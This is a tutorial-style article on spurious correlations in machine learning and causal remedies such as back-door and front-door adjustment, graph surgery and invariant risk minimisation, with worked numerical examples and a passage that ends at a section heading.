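# Removing spurious features with causal interventions, and what happens when the causal graph is wrong

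## What is a spurious feature, and what does it mean to intervene on one?

A spurious feature is a property of a model's input that predicts the label in the training data, but whose association with the label can change in other settings. The label is whatever the model has to predict, such as the animal in a photograph. A core feature is a property whose relationship to the label stays the same across the settings under consideration. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with pictures of cows and camels. Most people photograph cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can label nearly all its training pictures correctly by using a spurious feature, the colour of the ground, instead of the core feature, the animal's shape. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

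Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data. The model can use every feature, and the training objective doesn't favour the animal over the ground. Causal methods use a diagram of what causes what to try to remove the model's reliance on the ground.

In its older statistical sense, a spurious correlation is one that arises by chance or from a third variable. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found very few papers with a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, was one a human would not use, or did social harm. The definition above is based on failure to generalise, and it can conflict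 with the statistical one. For example, tide height and night-time brightness both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. A statistician would call their correlation spurious, but it is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict tides from brightness fairly well.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A missing arrow means we assume there is no direct effect. The graph for the animal pictures needs only four variables: the habitat, the animal, the background and the photograph. The habitat affects the animal and the background, which both affect the photograph. No arrow joins the animal to the background, because the color of the ground does not change which animal is there.

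A structural causal model adds to the causal graph the functions and noise that generate each variable from its direct causes. In the notation of Arjovsky and colleagues, each variable X<sub>i</sub> has an equation X<sub>i</sub> ← f<sub>i</sub>(Pa(X<sub>i</sub>), N<sub>i</sub>), where Pa(X<sub>i</sub>) is the set of its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and N<sub>i</sub> is independent noise. Running the equations in order, causes first, produces one data point. For example, suppose the habitat is pasture or desert with equal probability. The animal is a cow with probability 0.9 in pasture and 0.1 in desert. The background is grass in pasture and sand in desert, and the camera records the result.

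An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a value from outside. In the usual account, given in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026), the assigned value replaces the variable's equation, which deletes the arrows into that variable on the graph. Setting the background to grass deletes the arrow from habitat to background and leaves the other equations alone. Observing grass and putting it there therefore give different probabilities of a cow. Of the pictures that happen to have grass, 90% show a cow, so P(cow | background = grass) = 0.9. If someone rolled out turf behind every animal, half the animals would still be camels, so P(cow | do(background = grass)) = 0.5.

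The intervention changes the photograph's background but not the animal, so if a classifier's answer shifts, the classifier is using the background. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, quantify a related idea. They take a picture of a boat on blue water and replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, while keeping the water. They then measure the covariance between the model's output on such altered inputs and the original labels, which is zero for a model that ignores the background.

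Some interventions can be carried out directly, such as walking a cow onto a beach or editing an image. But Bell and Wang note that most models learn from a static snapshot of the world, which rules out experiments. A causal graph sometimes makes it possible to estimate an intervention's effect without one. Judea Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) sets out three rules for rewriting an expression that contains a do(x). If applying them repeatedly can remove every "do", the quantity can be estimated from observational data; otherwise, the graph and the observational data do not determine the answer.

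Arjovsky and colleagues use "intervention" a little more broadly, to mean replacing a variable's equation with any other equation, not only with a constant. Under this definition, each environment (a setting in which data are collected) is the result of an intervention. For example, suppose 80% of cow pictures have green backgrounds in one country and 90% do in another. The two countries could share the same graph and differ only in the equation for the background.

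### How a feature and a label become associated

The habitat in the example is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from product reviews. People who review books may be more positive than people who review clothing, and they may also give more "helpful" votes. Positive reviews will then tend to have more "helpful" votes across the whole site, even if a positive tone doesn't make a review more useful.

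Under selection, the association arises because entry into the dataset depends on both variables. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews, a number that most romantic comedies reach but only excellent horror films do. Suppose that genre and quality are unrelated among all films, with half the films in each genre good and half bad, and that only the bad horror films fall short of 100 reviews. Then every horror film in the dataset is good, but only half the romantic comedies are. A model trained on this dataset would learn to associate horror with quality.

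Selection is one instance of conditioning on a common effect, where two unrelated causes become associated when we look only at cases with a particular outcome. That outcome can also be part of the input, in which case the predictor conditions on it whenever it processes that input. Veitch and colleagues give the example of the actor Adam Sandler. If he tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, then genre and quality are associated among reviews that mention him, regardless of how they are related among films in general.

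The label may also produce the feature directly, as when a hospital marks the scans of patients already diagnosed. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) treat such label-generated features as a separate mechanism alongside confounding and selection. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that an association can also be an accident of sampling. More data from the same source removes accidental associations but not the others, which are real in the training distribution and change only when the mix of products, the admission rule or the marking practice changes.

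### Reading independences off a graph

With more than a few variables, it is hard to judge by intuition which ones are associated, so we use a rule called d-separation. To find out whether two variables are independent given the values of certain others, we trace every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether each path is blocked. Three patterns can occur along a path.

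| Pattern | When the path is open | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: U → V → W | Unless V is held fixed | Habitat → animal → shape in the picture. For a given animal, the habitat adds nothing about the shape. |
| Fork: U ← V → W | Unless V is held fixed | Animal ← habitat → background. Within pastures alone, the ground gives no further clue to the animal. |
| Collider: U → V ← W | Only if V, or something V affects, is held fixed | Animal → photograph ← background. If a blurred picture shows a brown patch and the ground was snow, the patch must be the animal. |

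A path is closed if it is blocked at any point, but two variables may still be associated if any other path between them is open. In the animal graph, the habitat and the photograph may be associated even when the animal is held fixed, because the path through the background remains open.

The rule is sound, meaning that every independence it derives from a correct graph holds in the data. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) credits the proof to Verma in 1986. The converse also requires faithfulness, the assumption that no independence in the data comes from effects that happen to cancel.

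*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) gives a medical example that shows how the rule is useful. The graph is causes → disease → symptoms, with arrows from the hospital to both the causes and the symptoms in its records. Holding the causes fixed closes the path from hospital to disease that runs through them, and the path through the symptoms is already blocked because the symptoms are a collider. The rate of disease for given causes is therefore the same in every hospital. Adding the symptoms to the predictor opens the collider, so the relationship between the predictor's inputs and the disease may differ between hospitals. This assumes, as Salaudeen and Koyejo state, that the same graph generated the data in every hospital, including those not in the training data.

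### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The medical predictor could use causes of the label, effects of the label, or both. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) named predicting an effect from its causes "causal prediction" and predicting a cause from its effects "anti-causal prediction".

Veitch and colleagues give text examples of causal and anti-causal prediction. Predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get is causal, because users read the text before voting, so the text causes the label.َPredicting a film's star rating from the text of its review is anti-causal. The reviewer's opinion of the film comes first and shapes the words, so the label causes the text.

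Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the causal direction matters because a mechanism that turns causes into effects normally carries no information about how common each cause is, so either can change without the other. In causal prediction, a new mix of inputs therefore gives no reason to expect a new relationship between input and label. In anti-causal prediction, the distribution of text for a given rating is stable, but the model needs the probability of a rating for a given text, which changes with the mix of ratings. Suppose the word "superb" appears in 40% of favourable reviews and 5% of unfavourable ones. If half of all reviews are favourable, a review with that word is favourable 89% of the time. If only one in ten is favourable, the figure drops to 47%, even though the word is as common as before within each group.

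The causal direction between input and label is not always obvious. Schölkopf and colleagues treat the recognition of handwritten digits as anti-causal, since the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In a dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues, a student objects that most image classification is causal, because a person looks at the pixels and then writes down a label. Both can be right about different labels. Predicting a radiologist's reading from an X-ray is causal, while predicting a biopsy result from the same X-ray is anti-causal. Grunenwald and colleagues class the sorting of news articles by topic as causal because the content determines the category, though one could also argue that the category determines the content, since a sports desk produces sports vocabulary.

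Data alone will not settle which of two variables causes the other. With only two variables, there is no conditional independence to test, and Schölkopf and colleagues show that either direction can fit the data unless we restrict the form of the mechanism, for instance by assuming that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise. The choice of causal graph matters for training. An independence penalty pushes a model's predictions to be independent of an attribute, and the penalty that suits one graph can be wrong for another.

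### What it costs to give up a spurious feature

Take a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two features that each point to 0 or 1. The core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature agrees 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. For a given label, the two features err independently. In the training distribution the four combinations look like this:

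| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share of training data | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 96% |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 4% |

The best guess is 1 in exactly the rows where the spurious feature is 1, and the core feature changes only the confidence of the guess. So the best predictor for the training distribution follows the spurious feature. It scores 90% on new data from that distribution but 10% on the test distribution. A predictor that uses only the core feature scores 75% on both.

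Dropping the spurious feature therefore lowers in-distribution accuracy by 15 points and raises out-of-distribution accuracy by 65 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used. If the spurious feature's agreement with the label fell only from 90% to 80%, following it would still be more accurate than following the core feature. The two would be equally accurate at 75% agreement. In a mix of cases from the training and reversed settings, the core predictor is more accurate once reversed cases exceed about 19% of the total.

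The numbers follow those in Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits any predictor based on shape to 75% accuracy, and then coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test. The same training on grey images gave 73.5% and 73.0%. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment. It reached 70.8% and 66.9%. In the training environments, IRM scored about 17 points below ERM. The grey-image result shows that about 14 of those points come from not using colour,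 and the remaining three or so come from the method's imperfections.

The stronger a spurious association is in training, the more accuracy a model that relies on it loses when the association reverses. In a similar simulation, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised colour's agreement with the label in training from 50% to 98% and reversed the association at test. As the agreement rose, ERM's training accuracy climbed towards 99% and its test accuracy fell to 14%, while the predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

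Grunenwald and colleagues measured the trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy when a shortcut reverses. They used real text but built in the shortcuts themselves, so they knew the causal graph. In each of three datasets, they inserted telltale words or filtered examples to create shortcuts through three mechanisms: label-generated features, confounding and selection. Across the nine combinations, invariant risk minimization (IRM) lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points of in-distribution accuracy relative to empirical risk minimization (ERM), and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed. The largest loss was on news articles with a confounded shortcut, where accuracy fell from 86.2% to 74.5% in distribution but rose from 24.4% to 69.9% under reversal. Complete reversal is a harsh test that favors any method that discards the shortcut, but it does not affect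 the in-distribution losses.

Some such loss is hard to avoid, because a predictor that can use both features can also ignore one, so the best predictor restricted to the core feature can at most match the best one that uses both on the training distribution. The two can tie when the spurious feature adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides. Bombari and Mondelli studied this case in linear regression and found that relying on the spurious feature can still reduce error when data are limited. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large coefficients because it reduces error on new data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty strength with the lowest in-distribution error lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature and where a stronger penalty would increase that reliance.

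ERM does not always fail. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) generated data from a small causal graph and mixed in some examples in which an intervention had broken the spurious association. When the core feature separated the classes cleanly and simply, ERM stayed robust until only about 1% of the training data came from the intervention. ERM relied more on the spurious feature when the core feature was harder to learn. Colored MNIST is close to a worst case because a quarter of its labels are wrong.

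All these losses arise even when the causal graph is correct. A wrong graph can cause another, for instance by leading a method to remove the core feature and keep the spurious one.

### What a method needs

A single training set, without further assumptions, is not enough to identify which feature is spurious. The table above would look the same if the 75% feature, rather than the 90% feature, were the one whose relationship with the label will reverse. A full causal graph can supply the missing information, and sometimes part of one is enough, such as the knowledge that the label causes the text and that genre should not matter. Data from several environments can also supply it. In Colored MNIST, colour's agreement with the label changes from 80% to 90% between the training environments, while shape's agreement stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore object to pooling and shuffling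 data from different sources, which destroys this evidence. Experiments provide the information more directly, because researchers set the suspect feature themselves and observe what follows. Without any of these sources, a method must rely on modelling assumptions, such as additive noise, that rule out some of the graphs the data would otherwise allow.

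## How does a known causal graph show which relationships are safe to use for prediction?

A known causal graph supplies formulas for estimating the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. Once a modeller has marked which mechanisms may change, the graph also shows which relationships will still hold after the change.

### Back-door adjustment

In the animal example, the back-door formula aims to recover P(cow | do) from ordinary photographs:

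P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z)

*Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compares the back-door formula, P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z), with the ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z | x). Here x is the background, y the animal and z the habitat. The two formulas differ only in their weights. When the background is grass, the ordinary version gives pasture most of the weight because grass usually occurs there, while the back-door version weights each habitat by how common it is overall. In this example, pasture and desert are equally common, and cows are 90% of the animals in pasture and 10% in desert whatever the ground looks like. The back-door probability of a cow is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

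The formula is valid if z blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between x and y that begins with an arrow into x, and if z contains nothing that x affects. The data must also include z for each case and have overlap, meaning that every value of x occurs with every value of z. The animal example lacks overlap because every desert in it has sand, so P(cow | grass, desert) can't be estimated from the data. A few pictures of desert lawns would make an estimate possible, but it would be noisy.

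### Front-door adjustment

If nobody recorded the confounder, a second formula sometimes works. It uses a mediator m, a variable that carries the whole effect of x on y. The graph is x → m → y, with an unmeasured u that affects both x and y:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>m</sub> P(m | x) Σ<sub>x′</sub> P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula in two steps. The only back-door path from x to m is x ← u → y ← m, and the collider at y blocks it, so P(m | do(x)) equals P(m | x). The path m ← x ← u → y confounds the effect of m on y, but holding x fixed blocks it. A back-door adjustment with x in the role of z therefore gives the inner sum, where x′ runs over all the values of x in the data. Chaining the two effects gives the full formula.

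Suppose a revision course raises exam marks by making students practise more, and motivated students both enrol more often and do better in exams. Front-door adjustment can estimate the effect of the course without measuring motivation, but it needs strong assumptions about which arrows are missing from the graph. The course must affect marks only through practice. Motivation must affect practice only through enrolment, which is hard to believe. There must also be students at every level of practice both on the course and off it.

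### Stand-ins for an unmeasured confounder

Researchers in computer vision and language processing often want to use these formulas when nobody has measured the confounder, such as "the scene" or "biases in the pre-training text", so they use a stand-in for it.

Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict which objects appear near a given object. Toilets usually appear near sinks, so the network may learn the sink's features instead of the toilet's. To average over contexts, they built a "confounder dictionary" of 80 vectors, one for each object category in the dataset, each the average of the image features for that category. Computing the back-door sum exactly would require running the output layer once per entry, so they average the scores and convert the result to probabilities once. This shortcut can be inaccurate when contexts disagree. If a two-way prediction has probability 50%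 in one context and 99% in another, the true average is 74.5%, but averaging the scores gives about 91%.

The larger assumption is that the dictionary captures the confounder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that colour, attributes and scene context also confound, and argue that objects are partly observed effects of these hidden causes. They also note that the dictionary may contain colliders, in which case adjusting for it would create spurious associations. They use a separate causal-direction score to filter out suspect training examples. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) instead fills the dictionary with parts of the question being asked, and *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) uses randomly selected correct answers from the training set.

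*Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (2024) tested a dictionary of scene features by replacing it with random numbers. The performance of two models fell by an average of 3.56% and 3.84% across three datasets. This shows that the dictionary's contents matter, but not that they represent the confounder, because informative extra features could help a model either way.

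Front-door versions need a mediator instead. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) uses visual attention, because the pre-training data that contained the confounder were no longer available. Zhang and colleagues use the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They sample many chains for one prompt, group similar ones, and take each group's share as P(m | x). They cannot compute the inner sum over all possible prompts, so they insert the worked examples most similar to the chain and have the model answer again.

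Zhang and colleagues' graph fits the front-door conditions only if the hidden bias affects the answer but not the reasoning. They say they omit the arrow from the bias to the reasoning for simplicity. They also cite evidence that a model's answer need not follow from its written reasoning, in which case the reasoning does not carry the prompt's whole effect. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that outside knowledge can influence both the question and the reasoning, which is another violation. To correct for this, it conditions on that knowledge, as does *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026). *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026) uses an even looser approximation, replacing the nested sums with the sum of two averaged feature vectors.

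A good fit to the data cannot validate any of these stand-ins. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) shows that changing one training weight can change an image model's predictions about an intervention while barely changing how well it fits the observed images. Higher benchmark accuracy is a reason to use a method, but it does not show that the method computed P(y | do(x)).

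### Marking what may change

To predict in a new hospital or country, a modeller also has to say which mechanisms may differ there. A selection diagram adds nodes labelled S to the causal graph, with an arrow from an S node to each variable whose mechanism may change. As *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) stresses, a modeller who leaves out an S node assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations. Selection into a dataset is represented by a different kind of node, which only receives arrows.

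A relationship is stable if it does not depend on S. For a label T and a set of features Z, that means P(T | Z) = P(T | Z, S), which we can check using d-separation. *External Validity* (2015) calls such a relationship directly transportable, because it applies to a new population unchanged. Other relationships apply only after recalibration. If two cities differ only in their age distributions, researchers can apply an experimental result from one to the other by averaging the age-specific effects over the second city's age distribution. The general condition, given in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, is that we must be able to use the rules of do-calculus to rewrite the quantity so that S appears only in terms without a "do", which we can estimate from data on the new population. Someone building a predictor for hospitals not yet chosen has no such data and can use only directly transportable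 relationships.

### Pruning and surgery in a medical example

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) describes a tool that diagnoses lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes chest pain (T → C), and aspirin relieves it (A → C). Smoking (K), which the records don't include, causes cancer (K → T). Doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers because they are at risk of heart disease (K → A). The biology is the same in every hospital, but the prescribing policy varies, which the graph shows as S → A.

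One way to get a stable predictor is graph pruning, which keeps only a set of features whose relationship with the label is stable. Here there are four sets to try:

| Features used | Open path from S to cancer | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, since the colliders at A and C stay closed | Yes |
| Aspirin | S → A ← K → T | No |
| Chest pain | S → A ← K → T, because pain is an effect of aspirin, and S → A → C ← T | No |
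| Both | S → A ← K → T | No |

How reliably aspirin use indicates smoking depends on the prescribing policy. Using chest pain alone has the same problem, because its frequency depends on who takes aspirin. Pruning therefore leaves no features, and the model predicts the average cancer rate for every patient.

The graph surgery estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues predicts from an interventional distribution instead. It treats each patient's aspirin use as if someone had set it from outside to the value in the record. This deletes the arrows into A, from K and from S, so the policy drops out. In the altered graph, the joint probability of cancer and pain is

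P(T, C | do(A)) = Σ<sub>K</sub> P(K) P(T | K) P(C | T, A) = P(T) P(C | T, A).

Multiplying P(T) by P(C | T, A), then dividing by the sum of that product over both values of T, gives P(T | C, do(A)). Neither factor depends on the policy, S. P(T) is stable because no open path joins S to T when nothing is held fixed. P(C | T, A) is stable because holding A fixed blocks S → A → C, and holding T fixed blocks the route through smoking (K), S → A ← K → T → C. The hospital can estimate both factors from its ordinary records without knowing who smokes.

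In an invented example, half of all patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer, so the overall cancer rate is 10%. Among patients with cancer, 60% of those on aspirin and 80% of the others have chest pain. Among patients without cancer, the figures are 5% and 20%. For a patient who is on aspirin and still has pain, graph surgery gives a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to cancer and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to no cancer, which works out to a 57% chance of cancer.

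In a hospital that gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, 70% of such patients have cancer. In a hospital with the opposite policy, 31% do. A model trained by ERM in the first hospital would still predict 70% in the second. The surgery estimate is 57% in both hospitals, which is not exactly right for either. It is the correct figure for a hospital where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking. Stability means that any hospital's data would yield the same prediction rule, but that rule may not be the best one for each hospital.

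Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every stable pruning predictor is also a surgery predictor. Surgery also works on strictly more graphs. It can be used when the label's own mechanism changes, a case in which no set of features is stable. If this happened in the medical example, surgery would drop P(T) and predict from P(C | T, A) alone, rescaled to sum to one, which treats cancer and no cancer as equally common.

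In practice, pruning has also made predictions less accurate for some people. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes how some US credit applicants paid strangers to add them to old, well-kept card accounts. This raised their scores without changing how they repaid debts. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore such shared accounts. Ignoring them left overall accuracy about the same, but lowered it for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. After warnings that this might break a rule on spouses' accounts, FICO instead gave shared accounts less weight.

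### When the graph does not determine the answer

Surgery requires the interventional distribution to be identifiable, which means that every causal model that has the given graph and produces the observed data must imply the same distribution. Suppose a graph has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both, and that X and Y always agree in the data. X might fully determine Y, or the hidden cause, a fair coin, might set both while the arrow from X has no effect. If someone sets X to 1, Y is certain to be 1 under the first explanation and has a 50% chance of being 1 under the second. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

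The ID algorithm decides such questions for any graph. It replaces each hidden common cause with a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects, and sorts the variables into groups connected by these arrows. It then removes unneeded variables one at a time, but it can remove a variable only if none of its direct effects is in the same group. In the medical example, smoking becomes a two-headed arrow between aspirin and cancer, which form one group, while chest pain is on its own. Aspirin's only direct effect is chest pain, so the algorithm can remove aspirin, and it returns P(T) P(C | T, A). In the X and Y example, Y is an effect of X and in the same group, so the algorithm can't remove X and reports failure.

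The ID algorithm is complete, so if it fails, no formula exists for that quantity given that graph and observational data alone. Other quantities may still be identifiable. The surgery procedure therefore tries conditioning on every subset of the features whose mechanisms do not change, then repeats the search with the label set by intervention. Among the distributions that the ID algorithm can identify, it picks the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. If every attempt fails, no surgery predictor exists for that graph, and the modeller must measure more variables, run an experiment, assume a particular form for the mechanisms, or accept bounds on the error.

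Identifiability results also assume that the graph is known. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) states that its analysis requires knowing enough about the structure of both domains to draw their causal diagrams.

### How surgery performed

Subbaswamy and colleagues first tested surgery on data simulated from the medical graph, with linear relationships and Gaussian noise, varying how strongly smoking affects aspirin use. They compared it with ordinary regression on all features and with the pruning method from *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015). Pruning uses data from several environments to search for a stable set of features. Ordinary regression had the lowest error when the effect of smoking on aspirin use was close to its training values, but its error grew quickly as the effect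 moved away from them. The error of surgery stayed flat. The error of pruning also stayed flat, but it was higher than that of surgery because pruning used no features at all.

They then repeated the simulation 500 times. In 70% of the runs, the pruning method kept every feature, so it was no different from ordinary regression. The simulation favours stable methods because the graph was correct by construction and the smoking effect varied far more at test than in training. The strength of the effect was drawn from a standard normal distribution in training, so it was mostly between −2 and 2, but it ranged from −100 to 100 at test.

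For a test on real data, the researchers predicted hourly bike rentals from temperature, "feels-like" temperature, wind and humidity, using 17,379 records from two years. Each test held out one season and trained on the other three from the same year. The true graph was unknown, so they assumed one in which unrecorded time-related factors confound the variables and the season changes the mechanisms for temperature, wind and humidity. If that graph was right, no stable set of features existed. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting the square root of the number of rentals.

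| Season held out | Ordinary regression | Pruning | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

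Surgery had the lowest error of any method in three of the eight cases. Its average error was 34.7, slightly worse than ordinary regression's 33.9. Anchor regression, which guards against shifts of limited size, did best at 33.5. Subbaswamy and colleagues observe that surgery tends to do well where ordinary regression does badly. But ordinary regression did worst in the third season of year 2, and surgery trailed it by the most in that same season, 54.8 against 47.7. The poor results for pruning are consistent with the posited graph but don't confirm it. On this evidence, a plausible but unverified graph gave no overall gain under the moderate shifts between seasons.

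### The worst-case theorem

The main theoretical argument for causal predictors concerns the worst case. Suppose the label is Y = f(X) + ξ, where f uses only the direct causes of Y among the features X, and the noise ξ averages zero but may include hidden causes that also affect the features. After any intervention on the features, the squared error of a predictor g is

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

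Some interventions set the features independently of the hidden causes, as a randomised experiment would. The last term is then zero, and the error of g is at least E[ξ²]. The error of f is exactly E[ξ²] under every intervention. So if the possible interventions include at least one of this kind, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than f. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues prove this in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020). Bühlmann gives the linear version in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), where the coefficients that minimise the largest error over all permitted environments are the causal ones.

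Under Bühlmann's conditions, a new environment may change the features in any way but must not act on the label directly or alter the mechanism that produces it. The proof above also assumes squared error and noise that adds to f. Using the theorem requires learning f from the training data, and an ordinary regression on the direct causes does not generally recover f when there is hidden confounding. If an intervention pushes the features beyond their training range, we also need an assumption about how f behaves there.

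Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for any stable set of features, whether or not they are causes. The predictor built on such a set has the smallest worst-case error over all distributions in which the set has the same relationship with the label. They emphasise that nobody can use training data to test whether this relationship holds in the test environment.

The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how bad the worst case could plausibly be. If the interventions are weaker than the theorem allows, another predictor can have a lower worst-case error than f. But Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor tuned to an assumed range of interventions can do worse than f when the real interventions fall outside that range.

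Surgery has a worst-case guarantee only in some graphs. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove the guarantee for cases where the interventional distribution equals an ordinary conditional distribution, or does not depend on the features whose mechanisms change. The front-door graph meets the second condition, so surgery is worst-case optimal there even though no stable set of features exists. The medical example meets neither condition, since P(C | T, A) depends on aspirin. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which the selection rule, which is based on training error, selects a poor predictor. Its error is 0.25 in training and 0.75 in the worst test environment, while always predicting the average would have given an error of 0.67 in every environment.

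### A stable effect can predict better than the causes

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give an example in which the causal predictor is far from the best. Ten binary features C cause the label Y. The label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. A feature W records the hidden factor almost perfectly in the two training environments but is a coin toss in the target environment. A feature Z is an effect of the label, and copies Y 90% of the time and W the rest. The mechanisms for C and W change between environments, and the mechanism for Z does not. The error rates of three classifiers were:

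| Classifier uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal classifier gets a fifth of cases wrong in every environment because it has no access to the hidden factor. The classifier that uses Z is wrong only when Z copied W and W differed from the label. Its error is at most 10% in any environment where the mechanism for Z is the same. This doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem, which allows interventions on Z that the selection diagram here rules out.

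A strict search for stable features would discard Z and keep only the ten causes. Holding Z fixed opens the path S → W → Z ← Y, so the exact relationship between Z and the label shifts slightly. Surgery does better by setting C and W from outside and predicting from P(Y | C) P(Z | Y, W). When the causes indicate one answer and Z and W both indicate the other, the weights are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for Z's answer and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the alternative. The product also favours Z's answer in every other case, so surgery's best guess always equals Z.

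Kühne and colleagues turn the idea into a general rule for graphs without hidden variables. They define a set called the stable blanket, which contains the label's direct causes, some of its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. They leave out any direct effect that is open to intervention or downstream of another direct effect that is. They prove that, in every environment, the best predictor built on the stable blanket has an error no higher than that of the best predictor built on the direct causes alone.

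Even using only the stable blanket can be too cautious. In one of their examples, the label is a fair coin toss, and a feature copies it either exactly or with some errors, depending on a switch whose mechanism changes. The stable blanket is empty, so the predictor always predicts 50%, with a mean squared error of 0.25. If the errors affect 10% of copies, a predictor that uses the copy can keep its error to at most 0.09 in every environment. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) also finds that the full stable set does not always have the lowest worst-case error, and proposes estimating that error for each subset and choosing the subset with the lowest estimate.

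Kühne and colleagues also tested stable effects on a physical device, a tunnel in which sensors measure a coloured light. The task was to predict a quantity derived from one sensor when an opponent could tamper with two others. A graph drawn from the device's partial documentation implied that only the colour settings of the light were safe to use. But some of the independences implied by that graph did not hold in the training data, possibly because background lighting affected all the sensors. Adding two untouched sensors to the predictor lowered its error. A method that used no graph, and instead selected features by testing their stability across three training environments, chose the colour settings and the same two sensors.

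## How can a training penalty remove a spurious feature, and which penalty does the graph call for?

Graph surgery in the cancer example needed a causal graph whose nodes were the model's inputs. Nobody can draw a useful graph of that kind for image and text models, because it would need a node for each pixel or word. But datasets often record an attribute of each example that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of the film in a review. If we know how that attribute and the label came to be associated, we can derive a statistical property that any predictor ignoring the attribute must have, then use a training penalty to push the model towards that property.

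Veitch and colleagues call the goal counterfactual invariance. Let Z be the attribute, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if someone had set Z to z and left everything else alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′ and almost every example. For instance, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a review changes the apparent genre from comedy to romance, and the predicted star rating should stay the same. Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so we cannot check the equation directly.

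### From the graph to an independence condition

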